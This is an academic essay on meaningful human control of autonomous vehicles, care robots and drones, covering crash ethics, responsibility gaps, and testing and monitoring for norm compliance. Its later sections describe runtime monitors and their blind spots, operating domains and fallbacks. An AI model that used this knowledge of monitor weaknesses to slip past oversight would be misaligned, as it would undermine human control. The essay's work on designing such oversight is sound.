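Many drivers exceed the speed limit a little, and police often tolerate it. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, said its cars could go up to 10 mph over the limit when the surrounding traffic was speeding. He explained that driving more slowly than everyone else can be dangerous. Other drivers brake behind a slow car, overtake it and lose patience. They may also find it easier to share the road with a car that behaves as they expect.

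In 2018 the Law Commissions asked whether automated vehicles should ever be able to exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge through a group of pedestrians. Human drivers do all of these things, sometimes for good reason. A car that always waits for pedestrians to move may wait indefinitely outside a stadium, and one that never mounts the pavement may block a fire engine.

The case for letting driverless cars speed is weaker than the case for these other exceptions. If two equally good cars start braking at the same place, one from 100 km/h and the other from 110 km/h, the faster car is still doing about 46 km/h where the slower one stops. Traffic already copes with slower vehicles. British lorries with limiters set at 56 mph share motorways with cars at 70 mph, and a driverless car at the legal limit can use the inside lane as they do.

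A company that decides to exceed the speed limit also differs from a driver who misjudges her speed, because it decides in advance for every car it runs and may profit from quicker journeys. American regulators have taken such decisions to break traffic rules seriously. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose driver assistance software could let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when no other road users were near. Many people drive that way, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration judged that the feature increased the risk of a crash.

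The strongest argument for tolerance is that legislators wrote strict rules expecting drivers and police to make sensible exceptions. If robots apply every rule literally, the law becomes stricter than legislators intended. A legislature can deal with this by writing the exceptions down, as the Highway Code does for solid lines, or by letting a person decide, as Germany does. Either is better than letting each manufacturer estimate how much lawbreaking the police will overlook. If neither exists and the car breaks a rule in an emergency, its maker should be ready to justify that afterwards, as a driver would have to.

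### Choosing whom to hit

The best-known moral question about driverless cars is whom the car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. For example, it might stay in its lane and hit an old man, or swerve and hit a child. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people around the world made nearly 40 million decisions about such cases in an online game. They tended to spare the young over the old and larger groups over smaller ones.

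In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, and held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Its rules give human life priority over animals and property.

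The commission opposed weighing lives by personal characteristics because each person has equal worth, which remains true even if most people surveyed prefer to save children. The 2021 German law accordingly requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

The commission was less clear about whether numbers should count. It allowed that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but it would not let a car trade one person's life for another's. One way to reconcile these positions is to look at when the choice is made. Before anyone knows who will be where, a policy that lowers the number of injuries reduces everyone's risk. Once the car has a particular pedestrian in view, steering into her to save two others uses her for their benefit. But this distinction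 is hard to apply to software, because engineers write it years in advance and it runs only when particular people are in view.

### Sharing risk in ordinary driving

Driverless cars shift risk between road users far more often than they have to choose whom to hit. A car that moves half a metre to the left makes a crash slightly less likely for the cyclist on its right and slightly more likely for somebody else. In 2020 a European Commission expert group recommended treating crash dilemmas as part of this wider problem of sharing risk fairly.

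Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp turned this idea into software in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Their program generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and predicts where other road users will go. For each path, it calculates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would probably do, which depends on factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact.

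The algorithm then compares the paths using five principles:

- Keep the total risk low.
- Give priority to whoever is worst off.
- Treat people equally by avoiding large differences in risk.
- Take account of who is responsible for creating a risk.
- Avoid any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, if a better one exists.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these norms can conflict. A car is travelling between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right, and can drive closer to either.

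| Risk, in arbitrary units | Keep nearer the cyclist | Keep nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 8 | 3 |
| Car's passenger | 1 | 6 |
| Lorry driver | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
| Highest individual risk | 8 | 6 |
| Sum of differences between each pair | 16 | 10 |

If only the total counted, the car would keep nearer the cyclist. If the last three rows count equally, keeping nearer the cyclist scores 33 and moving towards the lorry scores 26. The car takes the position with the lower score, so it moves towards the lorry and its own passenger bears more of the risk. The total would have to count more than eight times as much as each of the other two measures for the car to keep nearer the cyclist again. Whoever sets these weights is making a moral decision, and a passenger might reasonably want to know about it before getting in.

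Estimating harm accurately can also conflict with the ban on personal features. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a car that recognised age could estimate their risk better. Under the British draft principles, vehicles should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, which seems to require detecting age and disability. Slowing down for a child is compatible with the German rule, because it makes her safer without shifting the danger to anyone else. Steering away from her and towards an adult is much closer to what the commission prohibited.

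Acting on some accurate estimates would also have perverse effects. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet because she is more likely to survive, so her caution makes her the target. The principle of responsibility favors sparing her, since she has done more to protect herself and has created no extra danger.

A regulator can detect an unfair result without settling exactly how software should weigh risks to different road users. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and the annual monitoring could include separate injury figures for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers. A fleet that halved total injuries but hurt more cyclists than human drivers do would then fail that principle, whatever its software was minimising.

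## Whether control requires full compliance with every norm

A driverless car that passes one stopped school bus in a year has broken the law once, but it may or may not have been out of human control at that moment. According to the strict thesis, a robot is under meaningful human control only while it complies with every norm that applies to it, so the car was out of human control when it passed the bus.

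Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this thesis when they explain what tracking requires of driverless cars. They write that such a car must be able to "always comply" with all the traffic rules that the public authority sets. The argument for the strict thesis is short:

1. A robot is under control only if it tracks the relevant reasons, which means that its behaviour changes with them.
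2. A norm that applies to the robot, and that nothing outweighs, gives it a relevant reason.
3. A robot that breaches this norm has not responded to the reason.
4. Therefore the robot is not under control when it breaches the norm.

This argument is hard to reject because of how tracking is defined. Saying that a car tracks stopped school buses means that it would stop if a bus were stopped ahead with its signals on. We usually take such statements to cover what actually happens as well as what might have happened. If a bus is stopped ahead with its signals on and the car drives on, the statement is false on that occasion, however well the car behaved during the rest of the year.

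The thesis is also attractive in practice because it prevents a company from assuring the public that its cars are under control while they are breaking the law.

### When a robot cannot satisfy every norm

A robot can remain under human control without complying with every norm, because norms sometimes conflict. Suppose a hospital robot is holding up a patient who has lost his balance in front of a fire door. One norm requires the robot to support him and another requires it to keep the door clear, and for the next half-minute it cannot do both. If any departure from a norm meant a loss of control, no robot in this position could be under control, however well its makers had designed it, and a nurse in the same position would not be in control of herself.

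A defender of the strict thesis can avoid this result by counting only breaches. The norm about the door is overridden, so blocking the door for half a minute does not breach it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe the same pattern in people. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house may break the promise if her own mother needs urgent care. The stronger obligation to her mother justifies breaking the promise, and she does nothing wrong as long as she meets that obligation.

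This answer works only if one norm outweighs the other. Sometimes neither does, and Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons may not favour any one action. A robot that must then fail to satisfy one of two equally weighty norms would be out of control whatever it did. In a different argument, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on the principle that a person can have reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. By that principle, there is no reason to satisfy both norms together, so the robot commits no breach if it satisfies either.

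The strict thesis still holds in this form, but it requires compliance only with the norms that remain after someone has settled the conflicts between norms. In much ordinary driving, nobody has settled them. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes the tracking condition as a basis for guidelines in routine situations where the right behaviour is unclear. In those situations, an inspector has no agreed list of norms against which to measure full compliance.

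### What responsibility requires of people

Tracking comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, so it matters how much that theory demands of human beings. In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) compare three standards. Strong responsiveness requires that a person who had sufficient reason to act differently would recognise that reason and act on it. Weak responsiveness requires only that she would do so in at least one possible scenario. They reject the strong standard as too demanding and the weak one as not demanding enough, and adopt moderate responsiveness, which lies between them.

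The strong standard has the strange consequence that nobody is to blame for knowingly doing wrong. A person who knows she ought to keep a promise but breaks it out of laziness has failed to act on a sufficient reason. By the strong standard, she lacked control and is therefore not to blame. The strict thesis has the same consequence when applied to people, because any breach of a norm would show that the person lacked control and so excuse her.

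Moderate responsiveness sets different requirements for recognising a reason and for acting on it. Recognition must be regular and form a pattern that an outsider could understand. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate this with Eric, who is thinking of buying a ticket to the Super Bowl. He sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000. His verdict at $1,000 is sensible, but he does not grasp why the price matters.

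The requirement on action is much lower. The person only has to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario, although the philosopher Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who promised to collect a friend from the airport but is depressed and cannot get off the couch. She knows she ought to go, and she would leave her flat if it caught fire or if an hour outside would win her a million dollars. She therefore meets the moderate standard and bears some responsibility for leaving her friend stranded.

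Thomas, who breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on television, bears more responsibility. Coates and Swenson conclude that responsibility comes in degrees, depending partly on how different the circumstances would have to be for the person to act on a sufficient reason. Control can also come in degrees, which the strict thesis does not allow for.

This is a strong argument against the strict thesis for people, but robots need a higher standard. A car that stopped for school buses in only one possible scenario would be dangerous. Marcia understood what she should have done and can answer for failing to do it. If a car correctly identifies a stopped bus and then drives on, the cause must be a fault or a wrong order of priorities, like the one Waymo corrected in its recall, because a car has no depression or laziness to overcome. Designers should therefore hold a robot's reactions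 to nearly the same standard as its recognition.

Another reason not to borrow the low requirement on action is that its defence rests on a claim that may not hold for robots. Fischer and Ravizza claimed that the capacity to react to reasons is "all of a piece", so that a person who can act on one strong reason can act on others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing that psychopathy points to at least two separate systems for recognising reasons and at least two for reacting to them. Engineers can easily build such divisions into a robot by accident. The software that stops a car at a red light may have little in common with the software that stops it for a bus, so good behaviour at red lights is poor evidence about buses, and an inspector has to check responsiveness to each norm separately.

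### The commander's criminal order

Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a field hospital, and it does. If control requires full compliance with every norm, the drone was out of human control even though it followed the commander's order.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that conclusion. They hold that a system can pursue bad goals and still be under meaningful human control, because control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. This is why they said the commander who knowingly used her weapon for an unlawful attack was in control of it. In their view, the weapon responded to her reasons, though they were the wrong ones, and to the features of the battlefield that she wanted it to respond to.

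Veluwenkamp's account of tracking leads to the opposite verdict. He argues that a system must track normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. The commander's order does not count in favour of bombing patients. Their presence is a strong reason against it, even though the commander was indifferent to them, and the drone did not respond to that reason. Veluwenkamp remarks that many people find it hard to accept that a thoroughly bad man has reason to reform only if he already wants to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates his view for AI agents, holding that a system that responds only to whatever moves the person it acts for is not yet under meaningful control.

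Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's best reply appeals to blame. People care about control largely because it makes someone responsible, and few people are more clearly responsible than a commander who brought about exactly the crime she planned. Veluwenkamp himself first describes a system as under a person's meaningful control if she has the kind of control that makes her morally responsible. By that description, the drone was under the commander's control.

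Veluwenkamp answers this well by letting the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. The destruction of the hospital traces back to the commander, who understood the drone and could expect to be held accountable for its effects, so she is to blame whether or not the drone tracked the right reasons. His view also has practical support, because governments and companies offer meaningful human control as a safeguard, and hearing that a drone was under such control when it bombed a hospital would reassure nobody.

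Much of the disagreement depends on whether the system includes the commander. Fischer and Ravizza require the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, but they do not require that it be used successfully. The commander misused that capacity, but she had it, so the system of drone and commander was under control. This verdict also depends on the fact that the drone would have spared the hospital if she had told it to.

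It is better to consider the larger system when assigning blame, and the strict thesis is false for that system because a breach occurred under control. Someone who applies Veluwenkamp's account to the drone alone can keep the thesis for this case, but should add that the commander fully controlled her own decision.

A designer might also build a drone that refuses to attack hospitals. It would disobey a commander who ordered such an attack, but it could still be under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of legislators or designers instead of those of the person using it.

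### Compliance by accident

According to the strict thesis, a robot under human control will comply with every norm. Even if this is true, a record of full compliance does not prove that a robot is under control, though anyone who accepts the thesis will be tempted to treat it as proof.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an alleged case of software that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather. In its training pictures, many enemy tanks appeared under clouds and many friendly tanks under clear skies. If only enemy tanks were present under heavy cloud, the software would make no mistakes. Like the classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves, it would comply with the norm against firing on one's own side without tracking that norm.

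A robot can also lose its human controllers without changing its behaviour. If a care robot's manufacturer goes bankrupt and the only technician who understood the robot leaves the hospital, the robot may still respond to patients' distress and refusals as well as it did before, but nobody now knows its limits or expects to answer for it. The robot therefore fails the tracing condition, even though it still tracks the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such systems to brainwashed people.

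Shany and Shereshevsky's objection in *Programmed to Obey* has a similar structure. They assume weapons that obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, and still find something missing. These cases show that an inspector assessing control has to find out how a robot came to comply and who would be responsible if it stopped complying, though none of them refutes the strict thesis.

### A reasonable threshold

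Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond to the relevant facts, and they add that this threshold depends on the system's purpose. Their design guideline requires this responsiveness, or tracking, on a sufficient number of occasions, which is in tension with their demand that cars always comply with traffic rules. One way to reconcile the two is to say that a car must be able to comply with every rule, but that rare failures to use that ability do not put it out of control.

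They do not propose a figure, and a percentage would mean little by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-driving vehicle stops for 99.9 per cent of the stopped school buses it meets. A village shuttle that meets two such buses a week would fail to stop about once every ten years. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet two a day would fail to stop six times every school day. The shuttle and the cars are equally reliable, but few parents would accept six failures a day. A threshold therefore has to account for how often the robot meets the situation and how much harm a failure could do.

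### Veluwenkamp and Hindriks against responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base the threshold on risk. They reach this view by rejecting the idea that started much of the debate, the responsibility gap. Such a gap would require both of the suppositions with which their argument begins:

1. Suppose that a machine has done something for which blame is fitting.
2. Suppose also that it is impossible to blame any human being for it.
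3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
4. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it to someone, and the two suppositions cannot both be true.

The argument assumes that the machine itself cannot bear blame, because it is not a moral agent.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which blame is not fitting. In other cases, people overlook those who are indirectly to blame. When a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to blame, but an engineer's negligence may have caused the crash, and the engineer is then to blame just as a saboteur would be. Likewise, a company that deliberately has a machine do harm on its behalf is to blame for that arrangement.

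Veluwenkamp and Hindriks find another mistake in Sparrow's argument about killer robots. Sparrow pointed out that a human being who committed the same act would immediately face a charge of war crimes. They reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult soldier, and nobody expects to blame a young child. The comparison does not remove Sparrow's worry, though, because he had himself compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers and concluded that it is wrong to send them into battle.

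#### What a believer in responsibility gaps can say

The third step is the most open to challenge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "fitting" so that whenever blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can describe a gap differently, as a case in which a machine has killed a person, a human who had done the same would have been to blame, and no human is to blame for what the machine did. That description contains no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the comparison with a human killer misplaced, but that objection is separate from the argument about incoherence.

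Scholars still disagree about whether anyone owes the victims a response to their anger. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to older arguments about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* approaches responsibility gaps by asking how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. A widow may accept that the engineers were careful and still feel that an apology or a penalty is missing.

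The argument from incoherence also leaves the hard cases open, because it shows that either blame is not fitting or somebody is to blame, but not which. Others who deny that there is a responsibility gap make stronger claims. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, believes that the difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsibility, not a lack of it. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, one for cases in which it is hard to identify who is to blame and one for misaligned control.

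### Control gaps and acceptable risk

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the problem to worry about is a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its actual, causal control over what it does is weaker than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Today's robots lack this ability, but their makers can build them to behave as if they had it.

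Risk determines how much moral control is enough. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes has no control gap if she was neither negligent nor reckless, however terrible the result. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent. People forgive some failings because such failings are part of being human, but they need not forgive the same failings in a machine whose maker could have avoided them.

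This view separates control from compliance more clearly than any threshold for the number of breaches could. A driverless car that brakes badly on ice has a control gap even in summer, when there is no ice to make it breach a norm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap "latent". A car can also breach a norm once without having a control gap, if its overall risk was acceptable and its makers had taken proper care.

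They hold that the people who design, make and regulate robots have a duty to close control gaps. These people can improve the robot, enable its operators to intervene, or reduce the risk so that the robot needs less control, for instance by adding safety barriers or keeping drones away from built-up areas. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle should track human reasons. If the vehicle leaves those conditions, control and responsibility should pass properly to people.

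The account risks being circular. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer from the sober driver's blamelessness that her risk was acceptable. But whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have slowed down when the sun dazzled her, which is a question about acceptable risk. The account needs a standard of acceptable risk fixed independently of the accident.

#### Who should set the level

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that regulators set the standards and manufacturers often take part in testing. This describes current practice but does not settle who has the right to decide. A manufacturer is poorly placed to set the acceptable level of risk, because it earns money from every journey while other people suffer most of the injuries.

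The people who bear the risk have a better claim to decide how much failure is acceptable. A patient who can decide for herself may accept a care robot that sometimes fails to catch her, in return for being left alone, but she cannot accept that risk for another patient. Nobody can ask every cyclist in a city whether they accept the risk from self-driving cars, so a public authority has to decide for them after consultation, as the British government is doing with its safety principles. In war, the civilians most at risk usually have no vote in the country that launches the drone, which is a good reason to leave the minimum standard to international law rather than the attacking state.

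A low overall risk also does not excuse every breach. Some critics have read Veluwenkamp and Hindriks as saying that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, since the standard for machines may be higher. One can go further, because a surgeon with the best results in her hospital would still be to blame for operating while drunk, and a maker with the safest cars on the road is still to blame for a fault it could easily have corrected.

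### Norms with no acceptable rate of breach

Every sensor sometimes fails, and soldiers sometimes misjudge what they see. If the norm against attacking people who have surrendered required a measured failure rate of zero, it would forbid rifles as well as drones. Still, it sounds wrong to say that an armed drone may shoot one surrendering soldier in ten thousand.

The norm makes better sense as a limit on what people may choose. A logistics company may accept a few more late deliveries to lower its costs, but a weapons designer may not accept a few more attacks on surrendering soldiers to make a weapon fire faster, because no one is entitled to sacrifice other people's lives for speed. Likewise, if a care robot restrains patients who can decide for themselves, its maker may not tolerate one unlawful restraint in a thousand to save the ward a nurse's wages.

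Under a norm of this kind, a failure is excusable only if no feasible precaution would have prevented it, and choosing not to use the robot is a feasible precaution. A drone that cannot recognise surrender therefore should not be used to attack infantry, even if surrenders are so rare that its overall record would look excellent.

Whoever sets a detector's sensitivity has to accept some failures. But an inspector can still ask whether a safer setting was available and why the maker rejected it. A maker who answers that no available sensor does better has a stronger defence than one who answers that the safer setting would have slowed the drone down.

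### Two cars with the same score

A robot's total number of breaches can be misleading because it can fail one norm completely while following the others. In a hypothetical example, two driverless cars each face 10,000 situations where a norm applies, and each commits 100 breaches.

| Norm | Encounters for each car | Breaches by Car A | Breaches by Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 4,000 | 40 | 0 |
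| Keep a safe distance | 3,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Give way to pedestrians at crossings | 1,900 | 19 | 0 |
| Stop at red lights | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Stop for a school bus with its signals on | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both cars comply 99 per cent of the time. Car A fails about once in every hundred encounters with each norm. It usually changes its behaviour when a school bus turns on its signals, as one would expect of a car that tracks the norm imperfectly.

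Car B never stops for a school bus, whether the signals are on or off, so its behaviour does not track this norm at all. Bad luck cannot explain 100 failures in a row, because if Car B had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each time, the probability of that result would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Like Eric with his ticket prices, Car B lacks the pattern of recognition that moderate responsiveness requires, and its perfect record at red lights does not make up for this.

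Control requires a car both to track the relevant norms and to pose an acceptable risk. Car B may still be under control with respect to speed limits and red lights, and its owner could keep it off the road when school buses are running. Car A may also have a serious control gap, because a car that runs ten red lights in a thousand is far more dangerous than a careful driver.

Car A's breaches might also have a pattern that the table does not show. If all 19 failures at crossings involved people in wheelchairs, Car A would have the same kind of systematic failure with wheelchair users that Car B has with school buses. An inspector should therefore sort the breaches by who was there, the weather and the software version, as well as by norm.

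The table also cannot show why Car B drives past the buses. The car may never have learned to recognise the signals from its cameras, or somebody in the company may have told it to ignore them because stopping made passengers late. The record would be the same either way, but in the second case the car did what a person wanted.

### Four kinds of departure

When a robot departs from a norm, an inspector who wants to know about control therefore needs to establish which of four things happened.

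| Kind of departure | Is it a breach? | What it suggests about control |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden norm: a stronger norm required the departure | No | Nothing is wrong, provided that people have settled the priority and the robot follows it |
| Isolated error: the robot usually responds to the norm but failed this time | Yes | Control can remain if the risk was acceptable and the makers took proper care |
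| Ordered breach: a person chose the departure | Yes | The person was in control and is to blame, although on Veluwenkamp's account the robot did not track the right reasons |
| Systematic blindness: the robot does not respond to the norm, or to some of the cases it covers | Yes, whenever such a case arises | The robot is not under control with respect to that norm or those cases |

When one norm overrides another, someone should be able to name the stronger norm, and the robot should have kept as close to the weaker one as it could. A hospital robot that blocks a fire door while steadying a patient should move away once the patient is steady. If it stays there for an hour, it is no longer justified in blocking the door and has breached the norm.

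An isolated error should not keep recurring in the same circumstances. To check, an inspector can recreate the scene and vary it slightly. If the car now stops for the bus 999 times in 1,000, the original failure resembles a sober driver's accident. But if it fails whenever the sun is low behind the bus, the error was not isolated.

When a system consistently misses a relevant fact, it is often because the system tracks something that usually accompanies that fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that classified an incoming Argentine Exocet as friendly because the missile was French. The story may not be accurate in every detail, but this type of mistake is common. The system responded to the missile's make when its users cared about who had fired it, so it would have misclassified the next Argentine Exocet too.

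To recognise an ordered breach, the inspector has to find out what people knew and decided, because an order need not be explicit. Suppose Car B's maker did not know about the school buses when the first hundred incidents happened. That was systematic blindness, and the maker may be to blame for careless testing. Then an engineer reports the pattern, and the company keeps the cars running at school time because a repair would be expensive. Any later breaches are ordered because the company has chosen to let them continue, even though the car behaves exactly as before.

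## Testing whether a robot complies and remains under control

An inspector can classify a breach only after it has happened. To decide whether a robot may start work, or later continue, she needs evidence about both its behaviour and the people in charge of it. Good results on one do not make up for bad results on the other. For an armed drone, much of this testing can be part of the legal review of a new weapon.

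### Turning each norm into a condition

Before testers can check whether a robot respects refusals, someone must define what counts as failure. A checkable condition specifies the situation that triggers the norm, the required response, the time allowed and any exceptions. For example, when a patient says no or pushes the robot's arm away, the robot must stop within one second, unless stopping would make him fall, in which case it must lower him first. The trigger must be defined as carefully as the response, because it determines which moments count as tests of the norm.

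Most norms also involve something only a person can judge. The specification should mark that part and name the person who will judge it. The conditions below are examples.

| Norm | Condition that a test can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack people who surrender | The drone holds its fire once a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands | Whether an unfamiliar gesture means surrender |
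| Keep civilian harm proportionate | The drone does not fire if expected deaths exceed the commander's limit | Whether the limit suits the military advantage that day |
| Respect a patient's refusal | The robot stops within one second of a "no" or a push | Whether the patient can make this decision |
| Give cyclists enough room | The car leaves at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph | Whether a lawful pass was still inconsiderate |

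Some conditions that seem easy to check leave a moral judgement to the machine. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares a guided torpedo with an unmanned vessel that neutralises any contact it classifies as a threat. The torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch, whereas the vessel may have some freedom to interpret its orders. A test plan for the vessel would have to replace "threat" with facts that sensors can detect, or leave the classification to a person.

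Other conditions depend on what people think of the result. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car responds to her reason only if she considers the lane change smooth. An engineer can measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, but must first check that low jerk matches what drivers mean by "smooth".

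### Changing one fact at a time

A tester can check whether a robot tracks a fact, such as surrender, by running the same scene twice and changing only that fact. In the first run, an enemy tank drives down a road at dusk and the drone may attack it. In the second, the crew has climbed out with raised hands. If the drone attacks both times, it does not track surrender, however many lawful strikes it has carried out.

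The tester should also change facts that ought not to affect the robot's decision. Painting a hospital's white roof grey should not lead a drone to attack the hospital, and an image classifier should not mistake a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the picture.

Both runs in a pair matter. Suppose testers stage 200 pairs in which a patient accepts help with standing up in the first run and refuses it in the second. A robot that never helped anyone would respect all 200 refusals. Another robot might help in 198 of the first runs but stop in only 120 of the second. It would do what the patient wanted in about 80 per cent of all runs, yet ignore 40 per cent of the refusals.

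Simulation makes it easy to test a robot on thousands of pairs of scenes that differ in a single fact, but the robot may respond to flaws in the simulated images. Field tests avoid this problem, although actors who play surrendering soldiers never repeat a scene exactly. It makes sense to run most pairs in simulation and repeat a sample in the field. If the results differ, those from simulation are weak evidence.

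Facts can also matter in combination. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as rain, darkness and whether a pedestrian uses a wheelchair, produce 1,024 possible scenes. Six well-chosen scenes are enough to cover all four yes-or-no combinations for every pair of facts, so testers can start with those six and run more trials wherever they find a problem. They may still miss a fault that appears only when three facts combine, or one that depends on a fact nobody listed.

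### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability *p* of breaching a norm each time the norm applies, and testers see no breach in *n* independent trials. They can calculate an upper bound on *p* as follows:

1. The probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
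3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a breach, the testers can claim a rate of at most one breach per 1,000 encounters. The true rate may be much lower, but they cannot establish that from these trials. After only 100 encounters with school buses without a breach, they can claim a rate of at most 3 per cent. To claim at most one in a million, they would need three million trials without a breach. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the norm and the risk.

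An inspector may still approve a bad robot. If the true breach rate were exactly one in 1,000, the robot would get through 3,000 trials without a breach about one time in 20. An inspector who tested 20 norms this way, each with that breach rate, would on average see no breaches of one of them.

If testers see one breach, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a test plan that allows for one breach needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If engineers then change the software, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

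Each trial must also be an independent situation in which the norm applies. Replaying one recorded scene 3,000 times may add almost nothing to playing it once, and a million kilometres of motorway driving don't test whether a car stops for school buses.

The result doesn't hold in a new setting because the calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. A care robot may have responded correctly to 3,000 refusals on an orthopaedic ward, but on a stroke ward many patients cannot speak clearly. The old trials give no bound on how often the robot will miss those patients' refusals.

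The same limit applies when something unfamiliar happens on a familiar road. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian on it in March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If those trips had been independent and free of collisions, they would have supported an upper bound on the collision rate of about one in 17,000 trips. But they would have shown little about how the car would respond to someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, unless many of the trips had included such a person.

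### Monitoring and a safe fallback

After deployment, a runtime monitor can continue the tests. This separate software compares the robot's behaviour with the conditions in the specification and intervenes or raises an alarm when they do not match. It works best with its own sensors. If it takes its labels from the software it is checking, it will miss labelling errors, such as an unwilling patient labelled as willing.

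The monitor must also detect when the robot is about to leave its operating domain. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues argue that this domain should cover what a robot ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but should not be. To keep a robot inside its domain, they suggest geofencing, which confines it to an area on a map, and envelope protection, an aviation method in which software blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its limits.

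Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot always express them as numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the machine, to decide when the machine may cross such a limit. They also want people to be free to decide that nobody should use the machine at all.

A robot that reaches the edge of its domain needs a safe fallback. A car can usually pull over, and a drone can hold its fire and return to base, but a robot lifting a patient cannot simply switch off. Testers should trigger the fallback at difficult moments, such as when the patient is halfway out of bed or the car is in a tunnel.

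The operator should also decide in advance which test results would lead it to take the robot out of service. A hospital might decide to withdraw its robots if they ignore two refusals in a month. If it waits until then to decide, its managers may already depend on the robots to cover the night shift.

### Whether anyone can intervene

A fallback that hands control to a person works only if she knows the robot's limits, has enough time to act, has the authority to stop it and accepts that she is responsible. An inspector can test her knowledge by showing her scenes, including some in which the robot fails, and asking what it will do. To test her authority, the inspector can ask her to stop the robot during a busy shift and see whether anyone objects. She and her manager should give the same account of what she is responsible for.

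Time is the easiest of these to measure. A nurse who takes 15 seconds to notice an alarm and 45 seconds to reach the bed cannot protect a patient who will hit the floor in two seconds, but she may still be a good safeguard against a missed dose of insulin. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a driver who must suddenly take over in a difficult situation becomes a scapegoat for design faults, because she never really had control.

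Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it arises. Prior control leaves more time to think than realtime control but relies on older information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

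#### Four properties to look for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and the machine stays inside it.
2. The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
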